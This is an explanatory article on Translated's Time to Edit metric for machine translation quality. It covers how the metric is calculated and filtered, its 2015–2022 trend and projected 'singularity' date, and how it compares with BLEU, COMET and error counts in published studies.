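# Time to Edit: Translated's measure of machine translation quality

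## What does Time to Edit measure, and how is it calculated?

Time to Edit (TTE) is the average time, in seconds per word of the original text, that professional translators spend checking and correcting machine translation (MT) during paid work. The Italian company Translated uses it to judge MT quality. Better drafts need less correction, so TTE should fall as the software improves. In 2022 Translated published a falling trend in TTE from a pool of more than 2 billion edits, and its chief executive, Marco Trombetti, presented that trend as the speed at which translation software is approaching "singularity".

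Translated is the main user of TTE. Project managers see a TTE figure for each job in the company's translation software, and researchers have used TTE to compare MT systems in field tests. *Time to Edit (TTE)*, a later guide from Translated, also recommends the measure to businesses that buy translation and want to know how much work MT saves.

Translated records how long translators take to post-edit machine output, which means checking and correcting it until they can deliver it. That time depends partly on the standard they have to reach. Translated's *Machine Translation Post-Editing* distinguishes light post-editing, which stops once the text is accurate and understandable, from full post-editing, which continues until the client could publish the result. The same draft will therefore have a lower TTE with light post-editing than with full post-editing.

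Translators do this work in a computer-assisted translation tool, a text editor that splits a document into segments (usually sentences) and shows each one beside a box for its translation. The tool fills the box with a suggestion where it can. It searches a translation memory, a store of earlier human translations, for a segment that matches the new one exactly or nearly. If it finds none, it suggests machine output. The source of the suggestion matters for TTE because the time someone spends on a reused human translation is not evidence about MT.

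Translated's tool is Matecat, which runs in a web browser. The company built it with Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Trento, the University of Edinburgh and the Université du Maine, in an EU-funded project that ran from November 2011 to October 2014. By the end, Translated had switched its entire production to the tool and translated over 35 million words with it, according to MateCat's *Project Final Report*. Translated was now collecting editing times from ordinary paid jobs, without having to set up experiments.

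### The formula and the clock

Translated gives the calculation in its account of the 2022 presentation, *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*. For each segment:

TTE = total seconds spent on the segment ÷ number of source words in the segment

Suppose a translator works on a 20-word segment for 30 seconds and later returns to it for another 12. Dividing the total of 42 seconds by 20 words gives 2.1 seconds per word, or a little over 1,700 words an hour. Translated then averages over many segments.

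Time per word can be used to estimate how long a whole document will take, which is why *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) also prefers it to time per sentence. Counting source words has another advantage, because their number is fixed before translation starts, while the length of the translation varies with the language and the translator. In *Project Adaptation for MT-Enhanced Computer Assisted Translation* (Cettolo, Bertoldi and Federico, 2013), translators turned 3,332 English words from a software document into about 3,540 Italian ones, so counting target words would have made the same work look about 6% faster.

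The seconds come from Matecat's log. *The MateCat Tool* (Federico, Bertoldi and colleagues, 2014) reports that the software keeps a time for each segment and updates it whenever the translator opens or closes that segment. If a translator leaves a segment and returns to it later, Matecat adds the times of both visits, according to its help page *Quality report*.

The recorded time is how long a segment stayed open. If a translator answers the phone halfway through a sentence, the call counts as editing time. The raw data behind *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* included a value of 1,482 seconds, nearly 25 minutes, for one word. The measure can also miss work, because time spent reading up on a subject before opening the first segment isn't counted.

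Other tools count the time slightly differently. Phrase, a rival tool, times a segment from when the user clicks into it until they click into another. Like Matecat, it adds up repeated visits, but it doesn't count a return visit in which the user changes nothing, according to Phrase's *Thinking Time and Editing Time (TMS)*. Matecat's help page mentions no such exception, so the two tools could record different times for the same work if a user rereads a finished sentence to check it and changes nothing.

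### The 2012 field test

Researchers were timing post-editors before 2011, the year to which Translated dates its method. Translated describes TTE as its own metric, though perhaps only the name is. Federico, Cattelan and Trombetti (2012), in *Measuring User Productivity in Machine Translation Enhanced Computer Assisted Translation*, cite a 2009 experiment in which Ana Guerberof timed eight translators segment by segment, and one from 2010 in which Mirko Plitt and François Masselot measured the speed of twelve in words per second. Federico worked at Fondazione Bruno Kessler, and Cattelan and Trombetti worked at Translated. The three wanted to time people doing their normal job, at their usual workplace and in a tool they already knew.

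Matecat was not ready, so the researchers added a plug-in to a commercial tool, SDL Trados Studio. Twelve professionals translated legal and information technology (IT) texts from English into German or Italian. The legal texts came from European calls for tender and the IT texts from an unpublished software manual. The translators had suggestions only from a translation memory for the first half of the documents, and from both the memory and Google Translate for the second half. They were free to ignore any suggestion and translate from scratch.

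The plug-in recorded only when a translator opened a segment and when the translator saved it. Federico and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether a translator was working on an open segment or had stopped. To deal with this, they discarded segments that took less than 0.5 seconds per word, reasoning that nobody reads and edits that fast, and segments that took more than 30 seconds per word. These limits removed about 2% and 4.5% of the words, respectively. Another 18% were lost because translators opened one segment and moved to another before saving the first, which left overlapping times that nobody could separate. Exact matches from the translation memory accounted for another 9%. Roughly 30% of the words were dropped, leaving 92,658.

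In the remaining data, MT saved the translators 27% of their time on average. Individual savings ranged from 4% to 52%, and the difference was significant at the 1% level for ten of the twelve translators. This is decent evidence that MT helped, but the size of the effect is less certain. Every translator received MT in the second half, on different text, so practice or easier passages could account for some of the gain.

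The MateCat project's third field test removed the difference in text by having each translator post-edit the same document twice, a month apart, first with a fixed MT system and then with one that learned from corrections. Speed rose from 1,891 to 2,298 words an hour, though practice remains a possible cause because the order was still the same for everyone. The MateCat report gives this increase in speed as a TTE gain of 21.5%. Time per word fell from 1.90 to 1.57 seconds, a cut of 17.7%. The project used "time to edit" for both words per hour and seconds per word, so a reader has to check which one a percentage refers to.

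### What segment length does to the figure

The 2012 data also show that short segments cost more per word. Federico and colleagues assumed that time grows in a straight line with length and fitted such a line to their measurements. With MT available, it was

seconds for the segment = 3.571 × words + 4.024

The 4.024 seconds are a fixed amount of time that a translator spends on every segment, however short. Federico and colleagues attribute it to tasks such as moving the mouse to the word that needs correcting. Dividing both sides by the number of words gives the time per word, 3.571 + 4.024 ÷ words, which falls as the segment gets longer. On this line, a 5-word segment takes 21.9 seconds, or 4.4 seconds per word, and a 25-word segment takes 93.3 seconds, or 3.7 per word.

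So the short segment looks about 17% worse, even though the average MT quality is assumed to be the same along the whole line. If a company's work shifted from full paragraphs towards menu labels and button texts, its TTE would rise even if the software stayed the same. The exact figures are specific to the MT and the tool of 2012. Any tool presumably still adds some fixed amount of time per segment, which becomes a larger share of the total as the time per word falls.

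### Why single times are of little use

In *Recommending Machine Translation Output to Translators by Estimating Translation Effort* (2013), Mathur, Ruiz and Federico tried to predict how long a translator would need for the next segment, in order to decide whether the tool should show machine output. They used the German IT part of the 2012 data, which covered four translators and 3,670 segments. They used "time to edit" to mean the time for the whole segment and "time for word" to mean the seconds per word.

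A separate linear regression for each translator used the segment's length, how closely the machine output resembled the source when translated back, and the translator's record on similar segments. On segments held back for testing, the predictions were off by an average of 12 to 28 seconds, depending on the translator. Much of their accuracy came from segment length. Leaving out the record on similar segments made little difference, and for two of the four translators it slightly reduced the average error or the overall scatter of the errors.

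One example shows why editing time is hard to interpret. The sentence "The other MLV gets selected" has five words, and the machine's German version needed only one change of word order. The model predicted an editing time of about 19 seconds, but the translator took 66, exactly as long as they spent on a 22-word sentence about software licences. The translator may have looked up the abbreviation or been interrupted, but the reason can't be determined from the log.

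Averaging over more segments reduces random error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of segments. If segment times scatter randomly around their true mean with a standard deviation of 40 seconds, the average of 100 independent segments has a standard error of 4 seconds. With 10,000 segments, the standard error falls to 0.4 seconds, or 0.02 seconds per word for 20-word segments. This supports Translated's claim that TTE has low variance over many segments. But averaging doesn't remove errors that shift all the times in the same direction. If all the segments get shorter, or everyone's editing tool gets easier to use, the average changes too, even over billions of edits.

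### Averaging segments or averaging words

There are two ways to take the average, and they can give quite different results. One is to calculate the seconds per word for each segment and average those figures, which counts every segment equally. The other is to divide the total seconds by the total words, which counts every word equally.

Mathur and colleagues printed the times for six segments by one translator, which is enough to try both:

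| Source words | Seconds | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 66 | 3.0 |
| 14 | 12 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 11 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 17 | 17 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 66 | 13.2 |

Together the six segments have 71 words and took 192 seconds, or 2.7 seconds per word. The average of the right-hand column is 4.2. Most of the gap comes from the five-word sentence about the MLV, but even without it the two methods give 1.9 and 2.4. The column average gives the two-word segment ("Add Role") the same weight as the 22-word sentence. Six segments chosen as examples can't show how big the gap would be in a large sample, but they do show that short segments raise the column average.

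Translated's 2022 account does not make clear which method the company uses. It refers to the average TTE "per word in the source language" and to averaging over many segments, and either phrase fits either method. In the research project's field tests, MateCat computed speed over all segments and edit times together, after cutting the fastest and slowest 5% of post-edits. That suggests dividing total editing time by total words, but Translated may not have done the same with its production data years later.

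A similar choice arises when combining translators' times. Cettolo and colleagues timed four people on an IT document before and after adapting the MT system to it, and reported an average TTE gain of 11.2%. That figure is the mean of the four people's percentage gains, one of which was negative. Averaging their times first gives 3.73 seconds per word before and 3.15 after, a gain of nearly 16%. The choice matters more when comparing figures from two companies than when following one company's trend over several years, provided that the company sticks to one method and the mix of segment lengths stays roughly the same.

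Even the unit has varied. The 2022 trend is in seconds per source word. Translated's *Inside Translation Quality*, a later page, defines TTE as the average number of seconds a professional spends on a segment, and its *Reducing Post-Editing Time While Getting More from Machine Translation* also refers to the time needed for a segment. The company's guide to post-editing allows either seconds per word or the overall time. The 20-word segment in the worked example would therefore have a TTE of 2.1 in seconds per word, but 42 in seconds per segment.

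Comparing times per segment can also be misleading. In Phrase's *98*, an analysis of more than 950 million data points, the average machine-translated segment takes 5.8 seconds to edit. Phrase includes unedited segments and drops any that took longer than 30 seconds. At a steady 2 seconds per word, that limit would exclude every sentence of more than 15 words.

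## Which edits were counted, and what trend did they show?

According to the trade news site Slator, Trombetti showed an early version of the trend at an online industry event in June 2022. He presented the research that September in his keynote to the Association for Machine Translation in the Americas, and Translated published a full account in December. The more than 2 billion edits came from 136,000 freelancers and covered material from literature to technical texts and speech transcripts.

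Translated picks translators for its jobs with T-Rank, which ranks freelancers on more than 30 factors, including past quality, punctuality and subject knowledge. Translated describes the 136,000 as the highest-performing freelancers worldwide, but they would be about a quarter of the little over 500,000 people T-Rank covers. Most of them also contributed little. Trombetti told Slator (2022) that 10,000 people had produced 90% of the data, an average of about 180,000 edits each, compared with about 1,600 for each of the others.

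It is less clear whose jobs these were. Translated's press release, *The Speed of Progress Towards Singularity in AI*, describes the edits as coming from client translations. But Trombetti told Slator that they also came from professionals who use Matecat for free, and the size of the pool suggests that he was right. He estimates about ten words per sentence, so 2 billion sentences would be 20 billion words. At 10 cents a word, the lower of the two prices he mentioned, that is $2 billion of work, or about 40 times Translated's 2021 revenue of $51 million. Discounts for machine-assisted work would narrow the gap but hardly close it. Either most of the edits came from jobs that weren't Translated's, or the count includes repeated edits of the same sentence. In the first case, T-Rank did not choose the translators, and Translated would have had trouble judging the quality of their work.

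The translators could choose their machine translation engine. In 2015 and 2016 the data came from Google's statistical system, which learned how phrases correspond across languages from large collections of human translations, and after that from Google's neural system. In 2018 Translated introduced ModernMT, a neural system that adapts to corrections as the translator works, and almost all the translators soon preferred it.

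### What Translated left out

Translated used only part of this pool. The right-hand column below is inference, because the company hasn't published the average with and without each filter.

| Filter | Likely effect on average TTE |
|---|---|
| Keep only completed jobs delivered at high quality | Raises it by removing fast, careless work |
| Keep only sentences with no translation-memory match | Raises it, because these are the harder sentences |
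| Keep only translations into English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese | Lowers it, because MT works well in these languages |
| Remove sentences that the translator did not edit | Raises it, because these take the least time |
| Remove sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word | Lowers it |
| Remove adaptation between variants of one language, such as British to American English | Raises it, because little needs changing |
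| Remove large customers' jobs | Raises it, because their customised MT needs less editing |

Five of the seven filters probably make MT look worse, so Translated doesn't seem to have picked them to make its software look good. *The March Towards AI Singularity and Why It Matters*, a post on ModernMT's own blog, says the company's systems for large clients were already doing better than the published trend.

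The filtered data cover only six target languages, which limits what the trend can support. But in TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023), Trombetti applies the forecast to "the top 10 languages" and texts of average complexity. He adds that the predicted moment may never come for some rare languages.

For a trend, it matters more whether a filter's effect changed over the years. The ten-second limit probably hides some of the improvement. A sentence that needed 15 seconds per word in 2015 would have been excluded, but if better MT later cut that by 40%, to 9 seconds, a similar sentence would be included and raise the later average. The limit is also much stricter than the 30 seconds of the 2012 field test, and it affects short segments most. On Federico and colleagues' fitted line, a one-word segment took 7.6 seconds on average, so a slight delay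 would exclude it. Removing large customers, on the other hand, probably makes the years easier to compare, because one big contract could otherwise shift the average.

Translated does not appear to have published how many of the 2 billion edits remained after filtering. *How Close Are We to Removing Language Barriers in Healthcare* (Trombetti, 2022) lists the same filters and shows the trend in a single chart, but doesn't give the size of the filtered sample, a table of yearly values or the raw data. Random error is unlikely to be a problem, since keeping even one edit in a thousand would leave 2 million. But without the count for each year, language and engine, nobody outside the company can check whether the later sentences resemble the earlier ones.

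### Unedited sentences and the one-second benchmark

Translated removed unedited sentences because, in its view, they "don't provide information about TTE". This is odd, because the company's goal is a translation that needs no editing. According to Slator, Trombetti said at the June event that TTE does not have to fall to zero, because his translators take about one second per word to validate a perfect translation. In *The Great Gap*, Warner describes this as the time needed to read a word, decide that it suits the text and move on. Translated calls the point at which MT reaches this benchmark the singularity in translation.

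An invented example shows what the filter does. Ten sentences are equally long, and approving an unedited one takes 1 second per word. At first, two need no editing and the other eight take an average of 3.5 seconds per word, so the average over all ten is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 3.0. The MT then improves, so that six need no editing and the other four take an average of 2.5 seconds per word. The overall average is now 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.6. The overall average has fallen by 1.4 seconds per word, but the average for edited sentences has fallen by only 1.0.

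The average for edited sentences can rise even when MT improves. Suppose that four of the eight edited sentences took 2 seconds per word and the other four took 5. If a new engine gets the first four right and changes nothing else, only the slower four still need editing, and the average rises to 5 seconds per word.

| | Unedited sentences | Average for edited sentences | Average for all sentences |
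|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| After, if the remaining edits also get faster | 60% | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| After, if only the easy edits disappear | 60% | 5.0 | 2.6 |

Phrase's *Where Machine Beats Memory in Translation Speed* keeps untouched segments in its averages for this reason, and gives an example in which including them lowers the average from 4.8 to 3.6 seconds.

If reading takes one second per word, a series made up only of edited sentences should level off somewhere above one second, even if the MT becomes almost perfect, because each sentence also takes time to correct. For example, a translator would need 20 seconds to read a 20-word sentence, and a 4-second correction would bring the figure to 1.2 seconds per word. The average over all sentences could get much closer to the goal of one second.

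The filter may now exclude most translations. Translated's *The world’s most reliable AI translator* reports a 2026 test of its latest system, Lara 3, on 16,800 translations from English into 21 languages. At least two of three professional translators rated 82% of them accurate. If translators left all of those alone, an edited-only series would cover only the other 18%. They would probably still change some to suit a client's terminology or style, so the true share is uncertain. Translated could settle this. It wrote in 2022 that the TTE of perfect translations had been stable, so it must have timed them.

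### The trend and the projected date

Average TTE fell from around 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 in 2022, according to TNW. Editing speed therefore rose from about 1,030 to 1,800 words per hour.

TTE fell by 1.5 seconds in seven years, or about 0.21 seconds a year. At that rate, it would take another 4.7 years to fall to one second, which puts the date around 2027. Rounding alone makes that date uncertain by a year or so. If the true starting value was between 3.4 and 3.6 seconds and the true final value between 1.9 and 2.1, TTE would reach one second between 2026 and 2028. The company's estimates are similar. Its press release gives "about six years", and its head of content told Warner that the date could be 2027 or 2029 as easily as 2028.

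*Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance*, a widely read report in MultiLingual, understates how fast TTE fell. It gives a decline of a little more than a tenth of a second per year and projects that TTE will reach one second in 2027 or 2028, but at that rate it would take until the early 2030s. The article's other figures, around 3 seconds in 2017 and just over 2 in 2022, give a decline of nearly 0.2 seconds per year, which fits the projected date.

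Two seconds per word is fast by industry standards. Most of the measured speeds in Slator's *Human Translation Speed 2023* (2023) lie between 700 and 1,500 words an hour, or 5.1 to 2.4 seconds per word. The slowest were for bank documents and a novel, and the fastest for news articles. Some of the difference may come from Matecat's clock, which runs only while a segment is open, and from the ten-second limit. Yet the MateCat project's third field test had measured less than 2 seconds per word by 2014, before the published trend starts at 3.5 seconds. The level evidently depends heavily on the texts and the translators. The one-second benchmark is therefore a fair target only if Translated measured it on similar texts with similar translators, and the company has not published its method.

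### Why was the line so straight?

Translated had expected progress to be less regular. Its initial hypothesis is that each further improvement needs exponentially more resources than the last, and that resources have been growing exponentially too. In symbols, if R stands for resources,

TTE = a − b × log R

where a and b are constants. If R grows by the same percentage every year, log R rises by the same amount every year, and TTE falls in a straight line.

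According to Translated, computing power doubles every two years and the number of words translated grows by 6.2% a year. Translated also cites OpenAI's figure that the computation needed to train a model fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Over seven years, computing power would grow 11-fold. Combined with the 44-fold reduction, that is roughly a 500-fold increase in effective computing power, while the amount of translated text grows by only half. If that increase saved 1.5 seconds, saving another full second would require a further increase of about 63-fold.

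The hypothesis is reasonable, but these numbers hardly test it because they describe the whole industry, and OpenAI's figure comes from image recognition. A proper test would compare TTE with the computing power and data that went into each engine the translators used, which Translated hasn't published.

The decline in TTE may also not be linear. If the gap between TTE and the one-second benchmark shrank by about 12% a year, it would fall from 2.5 seconds in 2015 to 1.0 in 2022. TTE would then be 2.9 seconds in 2017, compared with 3.1 on a straight line, and the reported value of "around three" fits either. In 2027, when the straight line reaches one second, the curve is still at 1.5, and it never reaches one. Trombetti allowed for such a slowdown in *Marco Trombetti*, a MultiLingual interview, when he said that progress might take more years close to the goal.

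Translated was also surprised that TTE did not drop suddenly when major new types of model arrived. It suggests that translators switched when they wanted to, which spread the effect over time. That could explain some of the smoothness, but the company also reports that ModernMT "quickly" became the favourite of almost all its translators, and a quick switch to a much better engine should cause a visible drop. Another possible explanation is that TTE excludes unedited sentences. If a new engine mainly turns easy edits into sentences that need no edit, most of its benefit would not be measured. Comparing engines within the same month, with unedited sentences included, would show which explanation is right.

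### What would one second per word show?

If TTE did reach one second, translators could check MT in those six languages about as fast as they approve a perfect translation, and roughly twice as fast as in 2022. That would be a major commercial result, and for many texts a full check might no longer be worth paying for.

It would not necessarily mean MT had met every standard Translated has set. The press release compares MT with a colleague's translation, which may need correcting and so take more than a second per word to check. Trombetti told Slator that the company's stricter internal definition requires fewer than five minor errors per thousand words, delivery in under half a second and a cost below a thousandth of that of human translation. Translated has since also described singularity as the point where TTE approaches zero, which cannot happen if anyone still reads the text.

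An average can also hide rare but serious errors. If 999 ten-word sentences take 10 seconds each to edit and one with a dangerous mistake in a drug dosage takes 200, the average is 1.02 seconds per word. Other faults appear only across a whole document. Warner describes a University of Zurich study in which evaluators' preference for machine translations fell from 50% to 37% when they judged entire documents instead of isolated sentences.

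Translated (2022) argues that language requires an accurate model of reality, and that many researchers therefore see solving translation as the closest thing to artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn any intellectual task a person can. Trombetti goes further and presents the trend as the speed at which AI is approaching the point where it "transcends human intelligence".

The trend is evidence of progress on one difficult task. A system could reach a low average editing time in six well-resourced languages without being able to do anything except translate, and Translated trained Lara 3 exclusively for translation. Translating any text, in any language and context, would be a much greater achievement, and perhaps would require something like general intelligence. To argue from the trend to general intelligence, one would also have to show that the same system can do other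 kinds of work.

### What happened after 2022

No TTE value measured after 2022 appears to be public, although Trombetti has kept making forecasts. Trombetti (2023) told an Italian parliamentary committee that progress was continuous and unstoppable, and that within the decade almost none of his translators could improve on MT in the main languages. When Translated launched the first version of Lara in November 2024, he brought the date forward. P.Sold, in *Translator aims for singularity*, quotes him as promising one second per word and "linguistic singularity" for the following year.

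Instead, progress slowed. In December 2025 Trombetti spoke at ai-PULSE, a Paris conference organised by the cloud company Scaleway. Scaleway's *Insights from ai-PULSE 2025* reports that the editing-time curve had flattened, the first slowdown since 2010, and that the projected date had moved to the early 2030s. Translated's *Translation and the Limits of Today's AI* (2025) confirms the slowdown, but neither account gives a figure in seconds.

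Trombetti blamed the flattening on the design of current language models, which produce text one piece at a time, rather than on a lack of data or computing power. If he is right, the 2022 explanation no longer holds, because growing resources have stopped producing the same improvement each year. But the curve might also have flattened because of how Translated calculates it. If Translated still leaves out unedited sentences, the curve would level off as the easy corrections disappeared, even if the MT kept improving at the old rate. The share of sentences that translators left unedited each year would help distinguish between these explanations.

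Some later articles make the 2022 figure look current. OKDIARIO's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (2026) puts TTE at close to 2 seconds "today", and Translated's *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft* describes a linear decline lasting over a decade and doesn't mention the slowdown.

Lara 3 may have changed the trend again. Translated's *Introducing Lara 3* (2026) reports the largest quality gain between any two versions of Lara, but it bases this on blind human evaluation and gives no editing times. In *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities*, Translated had already begun to chart its progress towards singularity in errors per 1,000 words.

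## How does editing time compare with BLEU, COMET and human error counts?

Most researchers compare MT systems by running each one on a fixed set of texts. They then score the output with a program, or pay people to rate it or mark its errors, rather than timing translators. These methods and TTE can rank two translations differently because they measure different things.

### What each measure calculates

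BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) compares machine output with a reference, which is a translation of the same text by a person. A program works out what share of the words in the output also appear in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. The formula combines these four shares, p1 to p4:

BLEU = length penalty × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

The length penalty lowers the score of output that is shorter than the reference. Scores run from 0 to 1, though most people multiply them by 100. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* notes that even a human translation won't reach 100, because no two people word a text identically. An untranslated text can score 3 or 4, since names and numbers often stay the same across languages.

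COMET (Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Evaluation of Translation) is a neural network that predicts the rating a person would give a translation. Its developers trained it on translations that people had rated. It usually takes the source, the machine output and a reference as input, though some versions need no reference. Unlike BLEU, it can give a high score to a good translation that shares few words with the reference.

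Edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turns one text into another. In post-editing, the two texts are the machine output and the translator's corrected version, and researchers usually divide the number of changes by the length of the corrected version. Edit distance needs no separate reference translation, but somebody has to edit the output first. It also leaves out abandoned attempts, so the distance is zero if a translator tries three wordings and then goes back to the machine's.

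Errors per Thousand (EPT) is the number of errors a reviewer marks per 1,000 words of translation. Three errors in 600 words give an EPT of 5. In 2022 Translated put raw machine translation at about 50, or one error every 20 words. Review by a top translator brought this down to about 10, and a second review brought it to 5.

### A missing "not" and five punctuation marks

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. The source has 20 words, and the correct translation has 20 words and five evenly spaced punctuation marks. One MT system leaves out a "not" in the middle. Another gets every word right but all five punctuation marks wrong. The translator takes 20 seconds to fix the punctuation, but 40 seconds to find and restore the "not", because the sentence reads smoothly without it.

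BLEU and edit distance usually count a punctuation mark as a word, so the reference has 25 units. Without the "not", all 24 remaining units match the reference, and so do 22 of 23 pairs, 20 of 22 triples and 18 of 21 sequences of four. After a length penalty of 0.96, the BLEU score is 0.89.

| | Missing "not" | Five wrong punctuation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 1 change (4%) | 5 changes (20%) |
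| BLEU, out of 100 | 89 | 47 |
| Errors per 1,000 words | 50 | 250 |
| Editing time | 40 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Seconds per source word | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Only editing time rates the missing "not" as the worse error. A reviewer could get the same result by giving serious errors more weight, but plain EPT (errors per thousand words) counts all errors equally. COMET's scores can't be worked out by hand because they depend on what its neural network has learned.

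The example depends on the 40 seconds, though. *Estimating post-editing effort* (Scarton, Forcada and colleagues, 2019) uses a missing "not" to make almost the opposite point. Its machine translation reads "Do buy this product, it's their craziest invention!" This could badly mislead a customer, but a post-editor only has to add one word. If the post-editor spots the error at once, TTE will be low even though it is serious.

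An error that the translator misses adds no correction time. Translated's error counts suggest that such misses are common. If raw MT has 50 errors per 1,000 words and 10 remain after review, a fifth survive, assuming the translators add none of their own. TTE therefore measures the work translators do, which may differ from the work the text needs.

### Translated's case for editing time

Translated argues that the only concrete way to define translation quality is by the average time people need to check and correct a text in real working conditions. Measuring this time is practical because it requires no reference translation, the data come from work that clients are paying for, and the judges are professionals who have to deliver the result. Time also converts directly into money, unlike a gain in BLEU. For a translator who earns $36 an hour, each second costs one cent, so cutting TTE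 from 3 seconds per word to 2 saves $10,000 on a million words.

Translated also objects that edit distance and scores for similarity of meaning are inconsistent in production, because content, translators' skill and deadlines affect them. This is only partly right. Those factors do affect how much a translator changes, but they also affect editing time. A BLEU or COMET score on a fixed set of texts can't depend on the translator's skill or deadline, because nobody edits the output.

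Translated says that more than 20 years of evidence shows that TTE is much more reliable than BLEU or COMET. The company doesn't appear to have published that comparison, and COMET had existed for only about two years when Translated made the claim.

Automatic scores are much better for developing MT systems. A program can score thousands of sentences in minutes and gives the same result every time. Different laboratories can also use the same texts, so their scores are comparable. Measuring editing time takes much longer. In their 2021 study of neural MT, Zouhar and colleagues had 15 professionals work on 15 versions of the same 99 short passages. At the average of 5.66 seconds per word, that is nearly 60 hours of work. Each person could edit only one version of a passage, since they would remember it the second time. Developers can't do this every day to check whether a change helped.

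### Does editing time capture mental effort?

Translated describes TTE as a measurement of "human cognitive effort". Whether that is right depends on the distinction Hans Krings made in 2001 between three kinds of post-editing effort, which Joss Moorkens explains in *Eye-Tracking as a Measure of Cognitive Effort for Post-Editing of Machine Translation*. Temporal effort is the time post-editing takes. Technical effort is the physical work of making changes, such as typing and deleting. Cognitive effort is the mental work of finding what is wrong and deciding how to fix it.

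TTE measures temporal effort, which Krings regarded as the combined result of cognitive and technical effort. TTE should therefore rise when a text needs more thought. But it also rises when a text needs more typing, and the total doesn't show which caused the increase.

There is some evidence that editing time reflects difficulties that edit distance misses. In *Post-Editing Technology and Practice* (O’Brien, Simard and Specia, 2012), a volume of workshop papers, Koponen, Aziz and colleagues compared 32 sentences that took a long time per word despite few changes with 32 sentences of similar length and edit distance that took less time. Wrong word forms, which are easy to fix, made up 18% of the errors in the fast group and 10% in the slow group. Words of the wrong part of speech, such as a noun in place of a verb, made up 5% and 9%. Mistranslated idioms were also more common in the slow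 group. The sample is small, and some sentences may have been slow only because of interruptions, although random interruptions would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

Eye-tracking gives less clear support. Moorkens had people post-edit 80 segments from English into Portuguese and counted fixations, which are pauses of the eyes on one spot. He used rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the segments in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The number of fixations correlated with editing time at 0.94 for four experienced post-editors and 0.67 for ten students. However, he seems to have used totals for whole segments, and longer segments tend to take more time and more fixations. The total duration of the fixations, another common measure of cognitive effort, correlated with the experienced group's editing time at only 0.43.

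A case study by Lacruz, Shreve and Angelone, in the same workshop volume, shows that typing can take up much of the editing time. They recorded one translator's keystrokes on 15 segments. Segments with at least four separate corrections took 112 seconds on average, compared with 62 for those with two or fewer. Pauses made up only about 12 of the extra 50 seconds. The sample is small, but the result fits the common-sense view that TTE measures thinking and typing together. TTE probably reflects mental effort better than edit distance does, but Translated goes too far in treating TTE and mental effort as the same.

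### Do better scores mean faster editing?

There would be little reason to collect editing time if automatic scores predicted it well. An early study, *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity* (Sanchez-Torron and Koehn, 2016), tested English–Spanish systems with professional translators and found that editing time fell by 0.16 seconds per word, or 3–4%, for each additional BLEU point. But the study used older statistical systems that had been deliberately made worse to get an even spread of quality.

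Zouhar and colleagues found no such pattern with 13 neural systems translating from English into Czech. Across all 13, each additional BLEU point was associated with 0.044 seconds more editing time per word. Among the eight best, it was associated with 0.514 seconds less, but these systems' scores differed by little more than two points, and they warn against reading the result as a real reduction in editing time. Translators took 5.1 seconds per word with the lowest-scoring system (25 BLEU) and 8.0 seconds with one of the best (37 BLEU), compared with 6.0 seconds without any MT.

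Systems with higher BLEU scores needed fewer changes, so BLEU predicted technical effort better than it predicted editing time. The weak relationship between BLEU and editing time may reflect noise in the timings as much as a fault in BLEU. Each system translated eight documents, and a different person edited each one, so a few slow translators could raise a good system's editing time.

The translators also edited a finished human translation without knowing that a person had written it. They changed some of it and took 3.2 seconds per word, more than three times Translated's one-second benchmark. The conditions differed from Translated's, and the human translation may not have been perfect, but the result shows that professional translators don't automatically approve a colleague's work at one second per word.

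An earlier study found that the relationship between BLEU and editing time varied greatly between languages. In *Perception vs Reality*, Gaspari, Toral and colleagues (2014) timed 20 media professionals, none of them trained in post-editing, as they edited statistical MT between English and German and between English and Dutch. A better BLEU score should mean less editing time, so the correlation should be negative. It was −0.93 from German into English, +0.53 from English into German, and about zero in both directions between English and Dutch. With all four directions combined, it was −0.28. Each direction had at most 21 documents, and in a sample of ten, a correlation of 0.53 could easily be chance.

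They also found that the machine output's BLEU score correlated at −0.23 with the time people took to translate the documents from scratch, without machine output. That is nearly as strong as its correlation with post-editing time. Some of the apparent link between BLEU and editing speed may therefore arise because difficult texts are hard for both machines and people.

Scarton and colleagues used a larger sample and had five professionals each edit the same 1,047 segments, which older systems had translated from English into Spanish. The first column of figures below gives the rank correlation between each measure and the average time per word, ignoring sign. For the second, they used one translator's data, or the ratings, to try to predict the other four translators' average time.

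| Measure | Average time of all five | Average time of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.33 | not reported |
| Human ratings of accuracy | 0.52 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Edit distance to the corrected version | 0.69 | 0.45–0.62 |
| Keystrokes per character | 0.76 | 0.54–0.60 |
| One translator's editing time | – | 0.58–0.63 |

Edit distance and keystrokes look much better than ratings in the first column, but they have an advantage there because they come from the same editing sessions as the times. Most of that advantage disappears in the second column. Even one translator's editing time predicts the others' times only moderately well, so the editing time for a single sentence depends a lot on who is editing. The ratings predict the others' times almost as well.

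Averages over many sentences are more reliable. Koponen and colleagues ranked eight English–Spanish systems using 1,464 edited translations and compared their rankings with an official ranking by human judges. The rank correlation was 0.95 for average time per sentence, 0.83 for seconds per word and 0.74 for edit distance. With only eight systems, these differences come from a few systems swapping places in the rankings. Even so, the results support Translated's practice of averaging and its preference for time over edit distance.

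None of these studies tested COMET, but Scarton and colleagues' result for human ratings allows a rough estimate. If COMET predicted such ratings perfectly, it would correlate with editing time at about 0.52, well above BLEU's 0.33. The evidence against BLEU is strong, but it doesn't show that TTE is better than newer automatic scores.

### How researchers and Translated test MT now

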